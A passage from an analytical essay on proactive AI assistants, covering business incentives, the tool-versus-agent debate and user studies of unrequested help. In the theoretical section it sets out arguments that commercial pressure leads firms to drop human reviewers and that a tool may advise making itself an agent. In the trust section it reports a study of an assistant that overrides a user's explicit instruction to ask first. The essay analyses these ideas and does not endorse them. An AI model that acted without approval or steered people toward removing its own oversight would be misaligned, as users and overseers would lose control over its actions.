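Simo argued for Pulse on grounds of fairness. Wealthy people have always had assistants who anticipate their needs, while the average American household spends nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands. OpenAI would make that support available to everyone over time. Simo never mentions revenue in the essay, but does write that each new source of data a user connects will create more actions for the assistant to take, which benefits the user and also gives them a reason not to cancel. VentureBeat reported at the time that some people questioned the need for Pulse and thought it might distract them.

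Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, similarly writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company exists to turn its research into broad benefit. There is no good reason to think that either executive is insincere, but their sincerity doesn't show whether OpenAI would have paid for these features if it had expected nothing in return. Simo said OpenAI intended to bring Pulse to everyone, but the company closed it without offering it beyond Pro, so the aim of wider access was not enough to keep the product going, whatever the reason for closing it.

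Statements to investors tend to be biased in the opposite direction. On an earnings call, Zuckerberg has a strong incentive to make Muse sound lucrative, particularly when Meta's spending is rising fast. American securities law penalises executives who mislead investors about facts, but it gives them much more leeway in forecasts. Muse's existing sales are therefore better evidence than the prediction that it will overtake Instagram and Facebook in revenue per user.

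Admissions of high cost look more trustworthy, since companies don't normally boast that a product loses money. But these admissions can also serve a company's interests. Elon Musk cited cost when a customer complained about usage limits, and OpenAI had an expensive plan to justify. The admissions are believable because the companies then acted on them, by cutting allowances and moving work to cheaper models.

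### Paying for data centres

Meta spent almost $35 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. SpaceX put $16.4 billion into AI infrastructure in the same quarter, more than twice its AI division's revenue. An amendment to Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, lists purchase commitments of $895.4 billion. Almost all of that is for computing and infrastructure, according to *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026).

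OpenAI has not filed an S-1, so less is known about its finances. Forlini reported that its latest funding round had raised $11 billion against a target of $30 billion. A month later, Forlini cited a report in The Information that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned. Forlini also cited a Financial Times report that the company was struggling to reach a reduced funding target of $20 billion.

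The companies' data centres were already full, which is evidence against the idea that they built too many and invented always-on agents to fill them. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg told investors in July there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk says that other companies press it for more and renew their contracts at higher prices.

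Companies' use of scarce computing capacity for agents is better evidence of commercial pressure than their use of spare capacity. Meta had offers to rent out its computers at a premium but preferred to build its own products because it expected higher margins. SpaceX aims to split its capacity evenly between its own products and its tenants, but Musk thinks Grok Bot may end up using most of it. Both companies are giving up fairly certain rent because they expect an agent to earn more, which is commercial pressure in the sense of an expected gain. That gain still depends on people wanting the agents, so this evidence doesn't count against the demand explanation.

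OpenAI's shortage of cash is harder to connect with its decisions. The reports of a missed funding target and a larger cash burn appeared after dots had launched, and OpenAI had been working on always-on agents since at least April. If the shortage affected any decision, it was probably the wider release in December. But offering an expensive product at a fifth of the price does not obviously help a company that is spending cash faster than planned. OpenAI might have done so to show investors that the product was growing, or because the product had become much cheaper to run, but documents support only the second explanation.

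### What an always-on agent costs

On 1 November 2026, a Grok Bot subscriber whose allowance had run out four days early asked Musk to reset it. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Less than two weeks earlier, he had told analysts with evident satisfaction that people were using the product more each week. Because subscribers paid a flat fee, their extra use raised costs without raising revenue. Some users called the new limits a "rug pull", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'*.

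The following evening, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that dots were "on the compute heavy side". Each dot has its own cloud computer, and a single errand can take many steps, each of which requires the model to read a page and decide what to do. Unlike a chatbot, which uses almost no compute between questions, an always-on agent has to keep checking for something to do, and most of those checks presumably find nothing.

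Suppose an agent checks its user's accounts every half hour, day and night, and each check costs 5 cents. That makes 48 checks a day, or 1,440 in a 30-day month, which would cost $72. On a $20 plan, the company would lose $52 a month, not counting the cost of the cloud computer or any errands the agent runs. The 5-cent figure is hypothetical but plausible, since at OpenAI's list prices it would pay for GPT-6 Astra to read 2,500 tokens, perhaps a few short emails, and write 500.

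If the cost fell to one-seventh, the same checks would come to about $10 a month, leaving half of the subscription. The fraction comes from OpenAI, which told reporters that GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more challenging everyday tasks. OpenAI measured this with LifeVal, its own test of errands such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists.

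| How often the agent checks | Cost per check | Cost per month | Left from a $20 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every half hour | 5 cents | $72.00 | −$52.00 |
| Every half hour | One-seventh of 5 cents | $10.29 | $9.71 |
| Every three hours | 5 cents | $12.00 | $8.00 |
| Every three hours | One-seventh of 5 cents | $1.71 | $18.29 |

An agent that checks every half hour breaks even on a $20 monthly plan if each check costs about 1.4 cents. A company can also break even by having the agent check less often, as Anthropic does with Duet. On the $100 plan, where dots began, even checks that cost 5 cents each leave $28 a month.

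The actual saving is probably smaller than six-sevenths. LifeVal measures whole errands, and a brief inbox check may not become cheaper by the same proportion. Dots had also been sending some tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, since early November, so Astra was no longer doing all the work that Sol could take over. OpenAI's comparison may also refer to what it charges rather than what it spends. It is still fairly clear that costs fell, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both models do better on demanding tasks while writing fewer tokens, and tokens a model writes cost more than tokens it reads.

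This supports OpenAI's explanation for the December release, since Fry had said a month earlier that bringing dots to a mass audience would take a breakthrough in efficiency. But OpenAI could have kept dots on the $100 plan and made a larger profit from each subscriber. The free Muse is probably the bigger reason it passed the saving on so soon.

### How costs and income change the decision to step in

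Computing costs and commissions pull in opposite directions. To see by how much, add the company's own money to Horvitz's rule, p > C / (B + C). Let k be what the company spends on computing each time its assistant steps in, and r what it earns, on average, from doing so. A company that gives full weight to its user's interests and then adds its own profit will have the assistant act when pB − (1 − p)C + r − k is greater than zero, which rearranges to

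p > (C + k − r) / (B + C).

In an invented example, wanted help is worth $1 to the user and an unwanted interruption does 25 cents of harm. With no money at stake for the company, the assistant should act when it is more than 20 percent sure the user wants help. If the user pays a flat fee, so that acting earns the company nothing extra, a computing cost of 5 cents per intervention raises the threshold to 24 percent, and the assistant holds back on some occasions when the user would have liked help. If each intervention also earns an average of 15 cents in commission, the threshold drops to 12 percent, and the user gets some interruptions that do more harm than good on average.

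So a subscription company's assistant may act on its own too rarely and a commission-funded company's too often, even when their models are equally good. But a subscription company also has a positive r if it believes notifications prevent cancellations. Cheaper computing strengthens the effect of either kind of income. Zuckerberg plans to make Muse ten times as efficient within a year and hopes for high profits within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). In the example, a tenfold fall in computing costs lowers the commission-funded assistant's threshold from 12 percent to about 8 percent.

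## Theoretical arguments that assistants will move from advice to action

Commissions and computing bills matter only under particular business models, and companies change those. An older argument, made by people worried about dangerous AI, holds that software will move from giving advice to taking action regardless of who pays for it, because software that waits for people gets less done. If that is right, companies would face commercial pressure toward action under any pricing plan.

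### Google Maps and the car

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was looking into the Singularity Institute, a charity that expected superintelligent machines to pursue goals of their own. He wondered why anyone would build such a machine to act at all. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of his phone call and emails with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, contains an early version of the idea later called tool AI.

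Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both first calculate which action would best serve a goal, given the available data. A tool then explains that action to a person, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to follow it or not. Programmers can nearly always separate calculating from executing, so Karnofsky thought they could omit the execution step and still have something extraordinarily useful and far safer. *Tools versus agents*, an early response, imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person can read the plans before either is carried out.

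Karnofsky didn't expect people to rush to let tools act on their own advice. He wrote that hooking up a car so that Google Maps could drive it was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". The car was only an analogy, but companies now sell rides in driverless cars, and many people buy them.

Tallinn pointed out at the time that if several groups had such systems, each would be under pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought this pressure hardly mattered, because the first reckless person to switch on such a powerful system would probably win outright. His reply doesn't apply to consumer assistants, because a company doesn't win outright by launching one a day before its rivals.

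Karnofsky also described how a tool might gradually gain autonomy, as developers let it skip human review of steps that had proved reliable. He suggested this only for data collection, but a company that did the same for sending emails and paying bills would end up with an agent.

### Amdahl's law and the human reviewer

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents. The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a result from 1967 about parallel computers. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to office work: if a fraction f of a job cannot go any faster, then speeding up everything else without limit makes the whole job at most 1/f times faster. When the rest of the job runs k times faster, the overall gain is

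speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k).

Branwen's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Here f is 0.5, so no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. (Small steps matter much less. Branwen writes that eliminating a step that takes 10 percent of the time raises output by at most 10 percent; the correct figure is about 11.)

Now take a job that needs five minutes of computation and five minutes of human review.

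| Computation | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 5.5 minutes | 30 seconds | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 5.05 minutes | 3 seconds | 101 times faster |

The argument depends on the last column. A company that keeps its reviewer gains almost nothing from the later improvements, while the gain from removing the reviewer keeps growing. At some point the company profits by replacing the reviewer with software that has worse judgment but answers immediately.

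Branwen adds that human reviewers eventually make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People who only approve a machine's choices also lose the skill they would need to check them. Users ultimately want results, as a driver wants to arrive and good directions are a substitute for that. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

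The arithmetic is sound, but how much it matters for a personal assistant depends on how urgent the task is. If an agent needs two minutes to rebook the traveller whose flight is cancelled at two in the morning, and the traveller approves at seven, waiting for approval causes more than 99 percent of the delay, and the last cheap seat may be gone. But someone whose car insurance expires next month gains nothing by having it renewed in two minutes instead of by the evening. Removing the approval request saves that person only the minute it takes to read it. For most errands, then, the incentive to drop approvals is much weaker than in trading.

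The reviewer may also know something that the software doesn't. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models a job as a collection of small decisions, some fraction of which need human judgment because nothing the agent has learned covers them. In this model, human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the job or stays constant, with no gradual transition between the two. Suppose one decision in twenty about a holiday depends on what the family likes. Planning two weeks then takes about twice as many answers from them as planning one, however good the agent is at everything else. A company can build the agent to stop asking, but then the agent has to guess. A trading firm can remove its overseer fairly safely because everyone knows the goal is profit, but only the family knows what it wants from a holiday.

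### Learning by acting

Branwen gives speed less weight than the argument that agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a part fails. If it tests random temperatures, it needs on the order of a hundred tests to get within a degree. If it chooses each temperature to halve the remaining range, it needs seven. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent with enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help should do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

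Most of Branwen's examples, however, are actions that affect a model's own computation or training, such as focusing on one part of an image, computing for longer on a hard problem or selecting training data. None of them requires access to a user's email, so a developer can use them all and still sell a product that only gives advice.

The learning argument applies more directly to unrequested help. Developers have a reason to let an assistant offer help, because it can't learn from users' reactions to offers it never makes. But it can also learn a lot by watching users. Horvitz built a scheduling program called LookOut that marked an email as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it, and learned from those examples without interrupting anyone. Watching reveals only the needs that users notice themselves, however, so it misses some of the cases where a proactive assistant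 would be most useful.

Branwen also uses Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, against him, calling it a "secret agent" that was designed as a tool and made into an agent by its commercial setting. Google presumably tests versions of Maps all the time to increase traffic and advertising revenue, drivers follow the directions, and their behaviour feeds into the next version. Something similar happened at YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that took account of the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. Neither product needed permission to act on anyone's behalf. So commercial pressure can make software steer people even when it only gives advice, and keeping an assistant reactive would not prevent that.

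Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* argues that, for many goals, the best plan a tool could suggest is some version of "turn me into an agent". This is because the tool is one of the resources its owner can use to achieve the goal, and it may be the most capable of them. The plan could make the tool an agent indirectly, for instance by arranging for people to consult it often and always follow its advice. Commenters objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop will stop. Armstrong answered that stopping is no protection if the suggested plan makes the tool an agent.

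The argument also has a mundane version. A chatbot asked how to avoid late fees may well give the sensible answer that it should watch the user's inbox for bills. It needs no hidden motive to give that advice, and the user decides whether to take it. One commenter worried that people would gradually turn a tool into an agent, since "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The assistants of 2025 and 2026 fit this description better than they fit the original argument.

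### Specialised models and separate services

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build agents and find them useful, but he thinks tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In his view, most of the intelligence comes from a very large model that learns to predict static data, and a light extra layer makes it useful. He estimated that prediction used 99.9 percent of the computing that went into GPT-3.5. That figure is out of date, because developers have since put far more computing into training by trial and error. But an assistant like a dot is still a general model with a set of tools and a trigger that starts it.

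If Barak is right, initiative is easy to add to a good enough model. A company can attach a timer and let the model read the inbox, or leave the timer off. Better models would then make proactive assistants possible but not inevitable, and something else, such as revenue or demand, would have to explain why companies attached the timer.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) disputes the assumption that general intelligence has to come as a single agent. He describes a world of separate AI services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop new services. People value AI for what it does, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability, so there is little practical reason to build one self-modifying agent that has them all. Developers can also test separate services more easily and use them to check one another's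 work.

Drexler also answers the argument from speed. He expects competition to lead people to give machines the decisions that need a fast response, as in missile guidance and trading. For slower and weightier decisions, a system that can choose well can also offer a short list of excellent options, and a person in a hurry can pick one by instinct. People can also approve a policy in advance. A traveller who tells an assistant to accept any free seat before ten o'clock has still made the decision, and loses no time if a seat comes up at two in the morning. Advance approval is a good reply to the argument from Amdahl's law, because the human step is finished before the assistant needs to act.

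But Drexler is arguing against a self-modifying general agent, which is far more extreme than an assistant that books flights. He allows for agents with bounded tasks, and for a service that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface. Muse would fit easily into his scheme. Drexler also calls human oversight a source of value, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything for them. But he warns that competition for market share can produce perversely seductive systems. He compares this to news that people spread whether or not it is true.

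### From doing the work to starting it

All these arguments are about autonomy. Branwen's trading program runs without confirmation, but a firm chose its goal and switched it on. RAND's economic comparison of a "Tool World" with an "Agent World" defines agents as able to do tasks autonomously at least as well as people and to copy themselves. An agent could meet that definition without ever starting a task unasked.

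Amdahl's law can partly support the argument that assistants will act without being asked. Once nobody reviews an assistant's work, the slowest remaining step is often waiting for someone to request it. A household might not notice until June that its internet bill went up in March, and then take another week to act. An assistant that finds the increase itself removes nearly all of that delay.

But a request also shows the assistant what its user wants, and without one it has to guess. The argument that autonomy leads to initiative must therefore also assume that the assistant guesses well enough for the benefits of its welcome work to outweigh the harm from its unwelcome work. Greater skill at carrying out tasks doesn't establish this. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) observes that more capable agents have left open the question of "who first decides what should be done", because common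 evaluations start by giving the system a complete instruction. An agent could pass all of these evaluations and still be very bad at judging when to start.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a recent web page from the If Anyone Builds It site, says that companies are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. That may be true, but users can want an agent that finishes a job without wanting it to choose the job. Someone could happily hand over a whole tax return and still be annoyed if an assistant started on it without asking.

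### When to act, ask or stay silent

We can test that further premise case by case with Horvitz's 1999 rule. The full rule also includes the option of asking the user, which matters a lot in practice.

LookOut read the email the user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz recommends choosing the option with the highest expected value for the user.

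Suppose that a right action saves the user 4 minutes, a wrong one costs 12 minutes to undo, and a question costs 1 minute whatever the answer. Doing nothing counts as zero. If p is the probability that the action is right, the expected gains in minutes are

acting: 4p − 12(1 − p) = 16p − 12

asking: 4p − 1.

Asking beats silence when p is above 25 percent. Acting beats silence when p is above 75 percent (16p > 12), but it beats asking only when p is above about 92 percent (16p − 12 > 4p − 1).

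| Chance of being right | Act | Ask | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10.4 minutes | −0.6 | 0 | Stay silent |
| 50% | −4.0 | +1.0 | 0 | Ask |
| 80% | +0.8 | +2.2 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | +3.2 | +2.8 | 0 | Act |

At 80 percent, acting is better than doing nothing, but asking is almost three times as good as acting. A company that compared its assistant's unrequested actions only with doing nothing would find them beneficial and might never notice that asking would have worked better.

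Asking is the best option only when it takes little of the user's time. In this example, once a question takes up 3 minutes, the two thresholds between which asking is best meet at 75 percent, so asking is never the best option. One badly timed interruption could plausibly take up that much time, and experiments can measure how much it does take. Horvitz argues that the more deeply someone is concentrating on another task, the surer the program should be before it acts. If the user is in a rush, the threshold falls because failing to help does more harm. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long emails, because people had spent more time on long messages before they turned to the calendar.

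A single probability can also obscure why an assistant is unsure. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) proposes that assistants should choose between acting, suggesting, asking, waiting and staying silent according to what they don't know and whether further interaction would settle it. An assistant that is 60 percent sure because it has never learned whether the traveller minds a connection should ask. If it is 60 percent sure because the airline may still reinstate the flight, it should probably wait, since the traveller can't settle that question.

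### When the company sets the threshold

Horvitz counts only the user's gains and losses. The earlier calculation added the company's computing costs and commissions but still counted the user's losses in full. A company might give those losses less weight, since the user spends the 12 minutes on the phone undoing a booking.

Suppose the company counts the user's 4 saved minutes in full, because satisfied customers stay. It earns the equivalent of 1 minute from every action, right or wrong, and bears only 3 of the 12 minutes that a mistake costs. A right action is then worth 5 to the company and a wrong one costs it 2. Its expected gain from acting is

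5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2,

so it prefers acting to silence above about 29 percent, compared with 75 percent for the user. At a 50 percent chance of being right, each action earns the company 1.5 on average and costs the user 4 minutes. No one at the company has to intend this. A product team that counts completed actions and complaints will end up with something similar if most people fix mistakes themselves without complaining.

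The minutes lost to mistakes affect the company's threshold more than its earnings do. If the company earned its 1 per action but bore the whole loss from mistakes, its threshold would be 69 percent, not far below the user's. If it earned nothing per action and bore only a quarter of the loss, its threshold would be 43 percent. A flat subscription with no commission therefore doesn't remove the problem, and compensating users for mistakes would do more to reduce it.

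The result also changes when the company's assistant can ask first. Suppose the company earns its 1 only if the user says yes, and gives full weight to the minute that the question takes. The assistant will then ask when the chance that the user wants the action is above 20 percent, and act without asking above 50 percent, although the user would want it to keep asking up to 92 percent. If the company also gives that minute only a quarter of its weight, the assistant will ask from 5 percent upward and won't act without asking until 87.5 percent. Users would get far too many questions and only slightly too many rash actions. That is closer to the products on sale in late 2026, which mostly suggest an action and wait for approval.

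Reputation can close the gap if mistakes drive customers away. For the company to share the user's threshold of 75 percent, each mistake would have to cost it another 13 minutes' worth of future business, or $6.50 if a minute is worth 50 cents. A company that expects to make $100 from a customer over the coming years would lose that much per mistake, on average, if about one mistake in fifteen led to a cancellation. That rate seems plausible for mistakes like sending an embarrassing email to someone's boss.

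Users can only punish mistakes that they notice and blame on the assistant, and only if they are able to leave. They quickly notice a wrong booking, but may never find out that the assistant chose a slightly worse hotel or renewed a service they would have cancelled. Even when they notice a mistake, switching to a rival is harder after they have spent weeks giving the assistant instructions. Users could protect themselves by setting the thresholds for action directly, as LookOut allowed in 1999, but they would still need to know how often the assistant was wrong.

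## Experiments comparing assistants that wait with assistants that step in

Horvitz's rule depends on how much an unwelcome interruption harms the user, and the examples so far have used invented figures for that harm. Researchers have tried to measure it, some by testing working assistants and others by describing assistants and asking people how they would react. Unrequested help has mostly raised people's output or left it unchanged, but their opinions of the help vary much more.

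### Programming with unrequested suggestions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with a proactive one, in random order. Both chatbots used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When a student stopped typing for a few seconds, the proactive chatbot listed suggestions, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could open, copy or ignore.

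Each student got one of three versions. The basic version made three suggestions at a time. The second version could also preview a suggestion as an edit to the student's code. The frequent version made five suggestions at a time and waited 5 seconds between batches instead of 20.

| Version | Increase in sub-tasks completed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% | 90% |
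| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent | 11.6% | 47% |

The frequent version raised output almost as much as the one with previews, but fewer than half the students who used it wanted it. Some called it distracting or annoying. A company that judged the two versions only by completed work would see little difference between them.

The comparison with the ordinary chatbot is seriously flawed as a test of initiative because that chatbot couldn't see the students' code, so they had to paste it in and explain what they were doing. Some of the extra output probably came from sparing them this work. *Omakase* (2026), which describes a proactive assistant for scientists, similarly reports that researchers disliked writing out a project's background and wanted the assistant to work it out from their existing documents. A company could give them that with an assistant that reads those documents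 but still waits to be asked.

Comparisons among the three versions don't have this problem, because all three could read the code. But only about 22 students used each one. The frequent version also lacked some of the instructions the others had, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more numerous.

Beginners may benefit more than experts from proactive help. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), 56 people played an escape-room game with a robot that either waited for questions or volunteered help. Among the 39 who had never tried an escape room, those with the proactive robot solved one puzzle in 36 percent less time and rated the robot as more competent. The 17 experienced players liked the robot more when it waited. But 17 is a very small group, and Chen and colleagues, whose students programmed in Python, found no significant difference in benefit between those with more and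 less experience of the language.

### The right moment

Professional developers are harder to study because they have their own work to do. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added a proactive feature to a JetBrains code editor and followed 15 developers through five days of ordinary work. The feature offered to improve the developers' code when they gave the AI an unclear instruction, declined an edit it had made, or committed their changes (recorded a finished piece of work in the project's history). JetBrains supported the research.

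| Moment | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% | Not reported separately |
| After an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a declined edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers welcome offers at natural breaks and resent them in the middle of a task, but the middle row doesn't fit this well. An unclear instruction also comes in the middle of a task, and developers opened nearly as many of the offers that followed one as they did after a commit. An offer after a declined edit is unusual because the developer has just rejected the AI's work and the assistant responds by proposing more. One participant said this felt "like advertisement". The figures may show mainly that people don't want a second offer right after refusing the first.

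Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a proactive suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for one they had requested. Part of this gap may be due to differences in the suggestions themselves. Of the requested suggestions, 42 percent were example code that the developer had to adapt, compared with 15 percent of the proactive ones, most of which were ready to apply. The averages also exclude rejected suggestions. The earlier example assumed that answering an assistant's question takes a minute, which looks about right for welcome suggestions. It is still unknown how long developers need to get back to work after an unwelcome one.

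The number of computers with active users fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day. Developers opened offers at a steady rate, but this could be because those who found the offers annoying had stopped using the editor.

Oh and colleagues found a much larger effect of timing in their study of 30 students and professionals, who judged written scenarios rather than using an assistant. In one scenario, the user is finishing a job application that needs 8 of the 10 points left in an AI allowance. The assistant could use 6 of those points right away to prepare material for the next application, or it could prepare the material overnight, when the allowance renews. Across three such scenarios, participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work in 26.7 percent of cases. They accepted help prepared while they were away in 97.8 percent of cases, even when it contained mistakes they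 would have to fix in the morning.

Timing alone doesn't explain such a wide gap. The immediate help took away something the user needed, which would be a drawback at any hour. And the question about flawed overnight work was whether people would use it rather than start from nothing, so the work didn't have to be very good. In a fairer comparison, the immediate help took ten minutes to review, used nothing the user needed and didn't put a deadline at risk. Participants still preferred the overnight version in 64.4 percent of cases. One participant who preferred immediate help wanted to be able to correct the AI if it went in the wrong direction.

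OpenAI retired Pulse even though it had the overnight timing that most of these participants wanted, so good timing was evidently not enough to keep a proactive product on the market.

It may also matter who chooses when the AI helps. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles, in three groups of 22. One group got no help. Another could press a button to have an AI make the next few moves. In the third, the AI stepped in whenever the player had done nothing for a length of time they had set before the puzzle began. Players earned less the longer they took, and they paid for help.

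Help at the press of a button and help on a timer both reduced wasted moves, with no detectable difference between them. The timer group ended with less money than the group without help, but it rated the AI somewhat more favourably than the button group did, though the simple comparisons of ratings fell just short of statistical significance. This is some evidence against the idea that people always prefer to ask for help. But the timer is more like a scheduled task than an assistant that chooses when to step in. The AI also always knew the shortest solution, so nobody had to deal with a bad move.

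An assistant that waits for a pause could still interrupt at the wrong time, because a person who stops typing may be stuck or may be thinking. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers who used a proactive assistant for a week felt its timing was good when the help matched what they were trying to do at that moment.

### Help that makes people doubt themselves

An offer of help can suggest that the person needs it. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor, and participants either requested help or received a message offering it. They then rated their willingness to accept the help and their "self-threat", which includes how much the help made them question their competence. A second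 experiment with 571 workers used an invented PowerPoint assistant and added a condition in which the assistant had already drafted the presentation.

| Helper | How the help began | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Offered unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Offered unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
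| PowerPoint assistant | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Offered unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint assistant | Draft delivered unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

When ChatGPT offered help unasked, self-threat rose modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.8 standard deviations when a colleague did the same. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from either, but the increase was smaller for ChatGPT because asking it for help was already somewhat uncomfortable.

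The offer and the finished draft produced about the same self-threat. Harari and Amir suggest that asking for permission may therefore not be enough to remove the negative psychological effect of unrequested help. But the draft was only an attachment that the user could ignore, so in terms of intervention depth, both versions were only suggestions. Someone who minds the two equally might still mind much more if the assistant sent the presentation to the client.

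The wording of the offer may also have hurt it. The assistant offered to help but told the user to upload the data before it had provided anything useful. *ProAgent* (2025) tested an assistant that uses sensors to follow what its user is doing. Participants preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to being asked whether they needed help, which they often saw as an unnecessary interruption.

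*When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) found larger effects among 92 people who imagined an AI taking over a programming task. Their satisfaction averaged 4.23 out of 7 when they requested the help and 3.14 when the AI proposed it. Their loss of confidence in their own competence was higher when the AI proposed the help, at 4.21 compared with 3.45.

However, the two scenarios also differed over code review. In the requested version, the user tells the AI that they will not review its code, whereas in the proactive version, the AI tells the user that they will not be able to. Most programmers would presumably dislike being unable to review the code, whoever had started the conversation. Proactive help lowered people's intention to use the AI by 1.64 points, and 1.41 points of that remained after Diebel and colleagues accounted for the loss of self-confidence.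 That loss therefore explains only about a seventh of the fall, which leaves room for another cause.

In *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) report an experiment with 199 software developers. Help started by an AI raised self-threat only when the AI was more competent than the developer. Better models could therefore make people feel more threatened, whereas the capability explanation predicts that people will use proactive assistants more as accuracy improves.

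*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found that proactive help increased self-threat more in tasks that mattered to people's identity. This matters less for a personal assistant that pays bills or books flights, because few people take professional pride in those tasks. The effect may be wider at work. In *The New Social Image*, people who watched videos of workplace AI generally reported more ownership of their work, and found it more meaningful, when the AI was less proactive.

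### Losing trust and regaining it

Oh and colleagues also had their participants read four records, each covering a week, of an assistant whose work was always correct but which did not always follow the user's wishes about when to ask for approval. In one record, a language student tells the assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar, and repeats this on the third day. On the fourth day, the assistant adds a 15-minute session without asking. In another, the assistant keeps asking for approval after the user has told it to go ahead. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at three points in the week.

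Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an assistant that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by 1.27 when it started respecting them again. When the assistant behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants considered its last action entirely appropriate.

Participants who read about consistently good behaviour raised their ratings by only 0.17 points after each good action. At that rate, winning back the lost point would take about six more good actions. Recovery might be quicker, because those participants already trusted the assistant and had little room to raise their scores. It might also be slower, because they read about a whole week in a few minutes and never had to let the assistant manage their own calendars.

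The assistant in these records disobeyed an explicit instruction. A proactive assistant's mistakes are mostly wrong guesses about preferences nobody has mentioned, which are less serious and which users may forgive more easily. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when a company's assistant ignores its settings than about proactive assistants in general.

Oh and colleagues also asked participants to choose between an assistant that did slightly incomplete work but respected the user's wishes and one that did complete work but ignored them. When the user wanted to approve actions first, participants chose the respectful assistant 68.3 percent of the time. When the user had delegated the task and the other assistant's mistake was asking an unnecessary question, they chose the respectful one only 15 percent of the time. People will accept a needless question in exchange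 for better work, at least until there are too many, but most will not accept an unauthorised action. This gives companies a good reason, besides legal caution, to have assistants suggest purchases and wait for approval.

Oh and colleagues tested whether current models can tell which users want to be asked first. They ran 23 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, including OpenClaw, on simulated users over simulated periods of 7 to 10 days. Claude Opus 5 did best, matching the user's preferred intervention depth 52.4 percent of the time, while the other models matched it between 39 and 51 percent of the time. The simulated users mostly wanted either a suggestion or an executed task, so choosing between those two at random might have done about as well.

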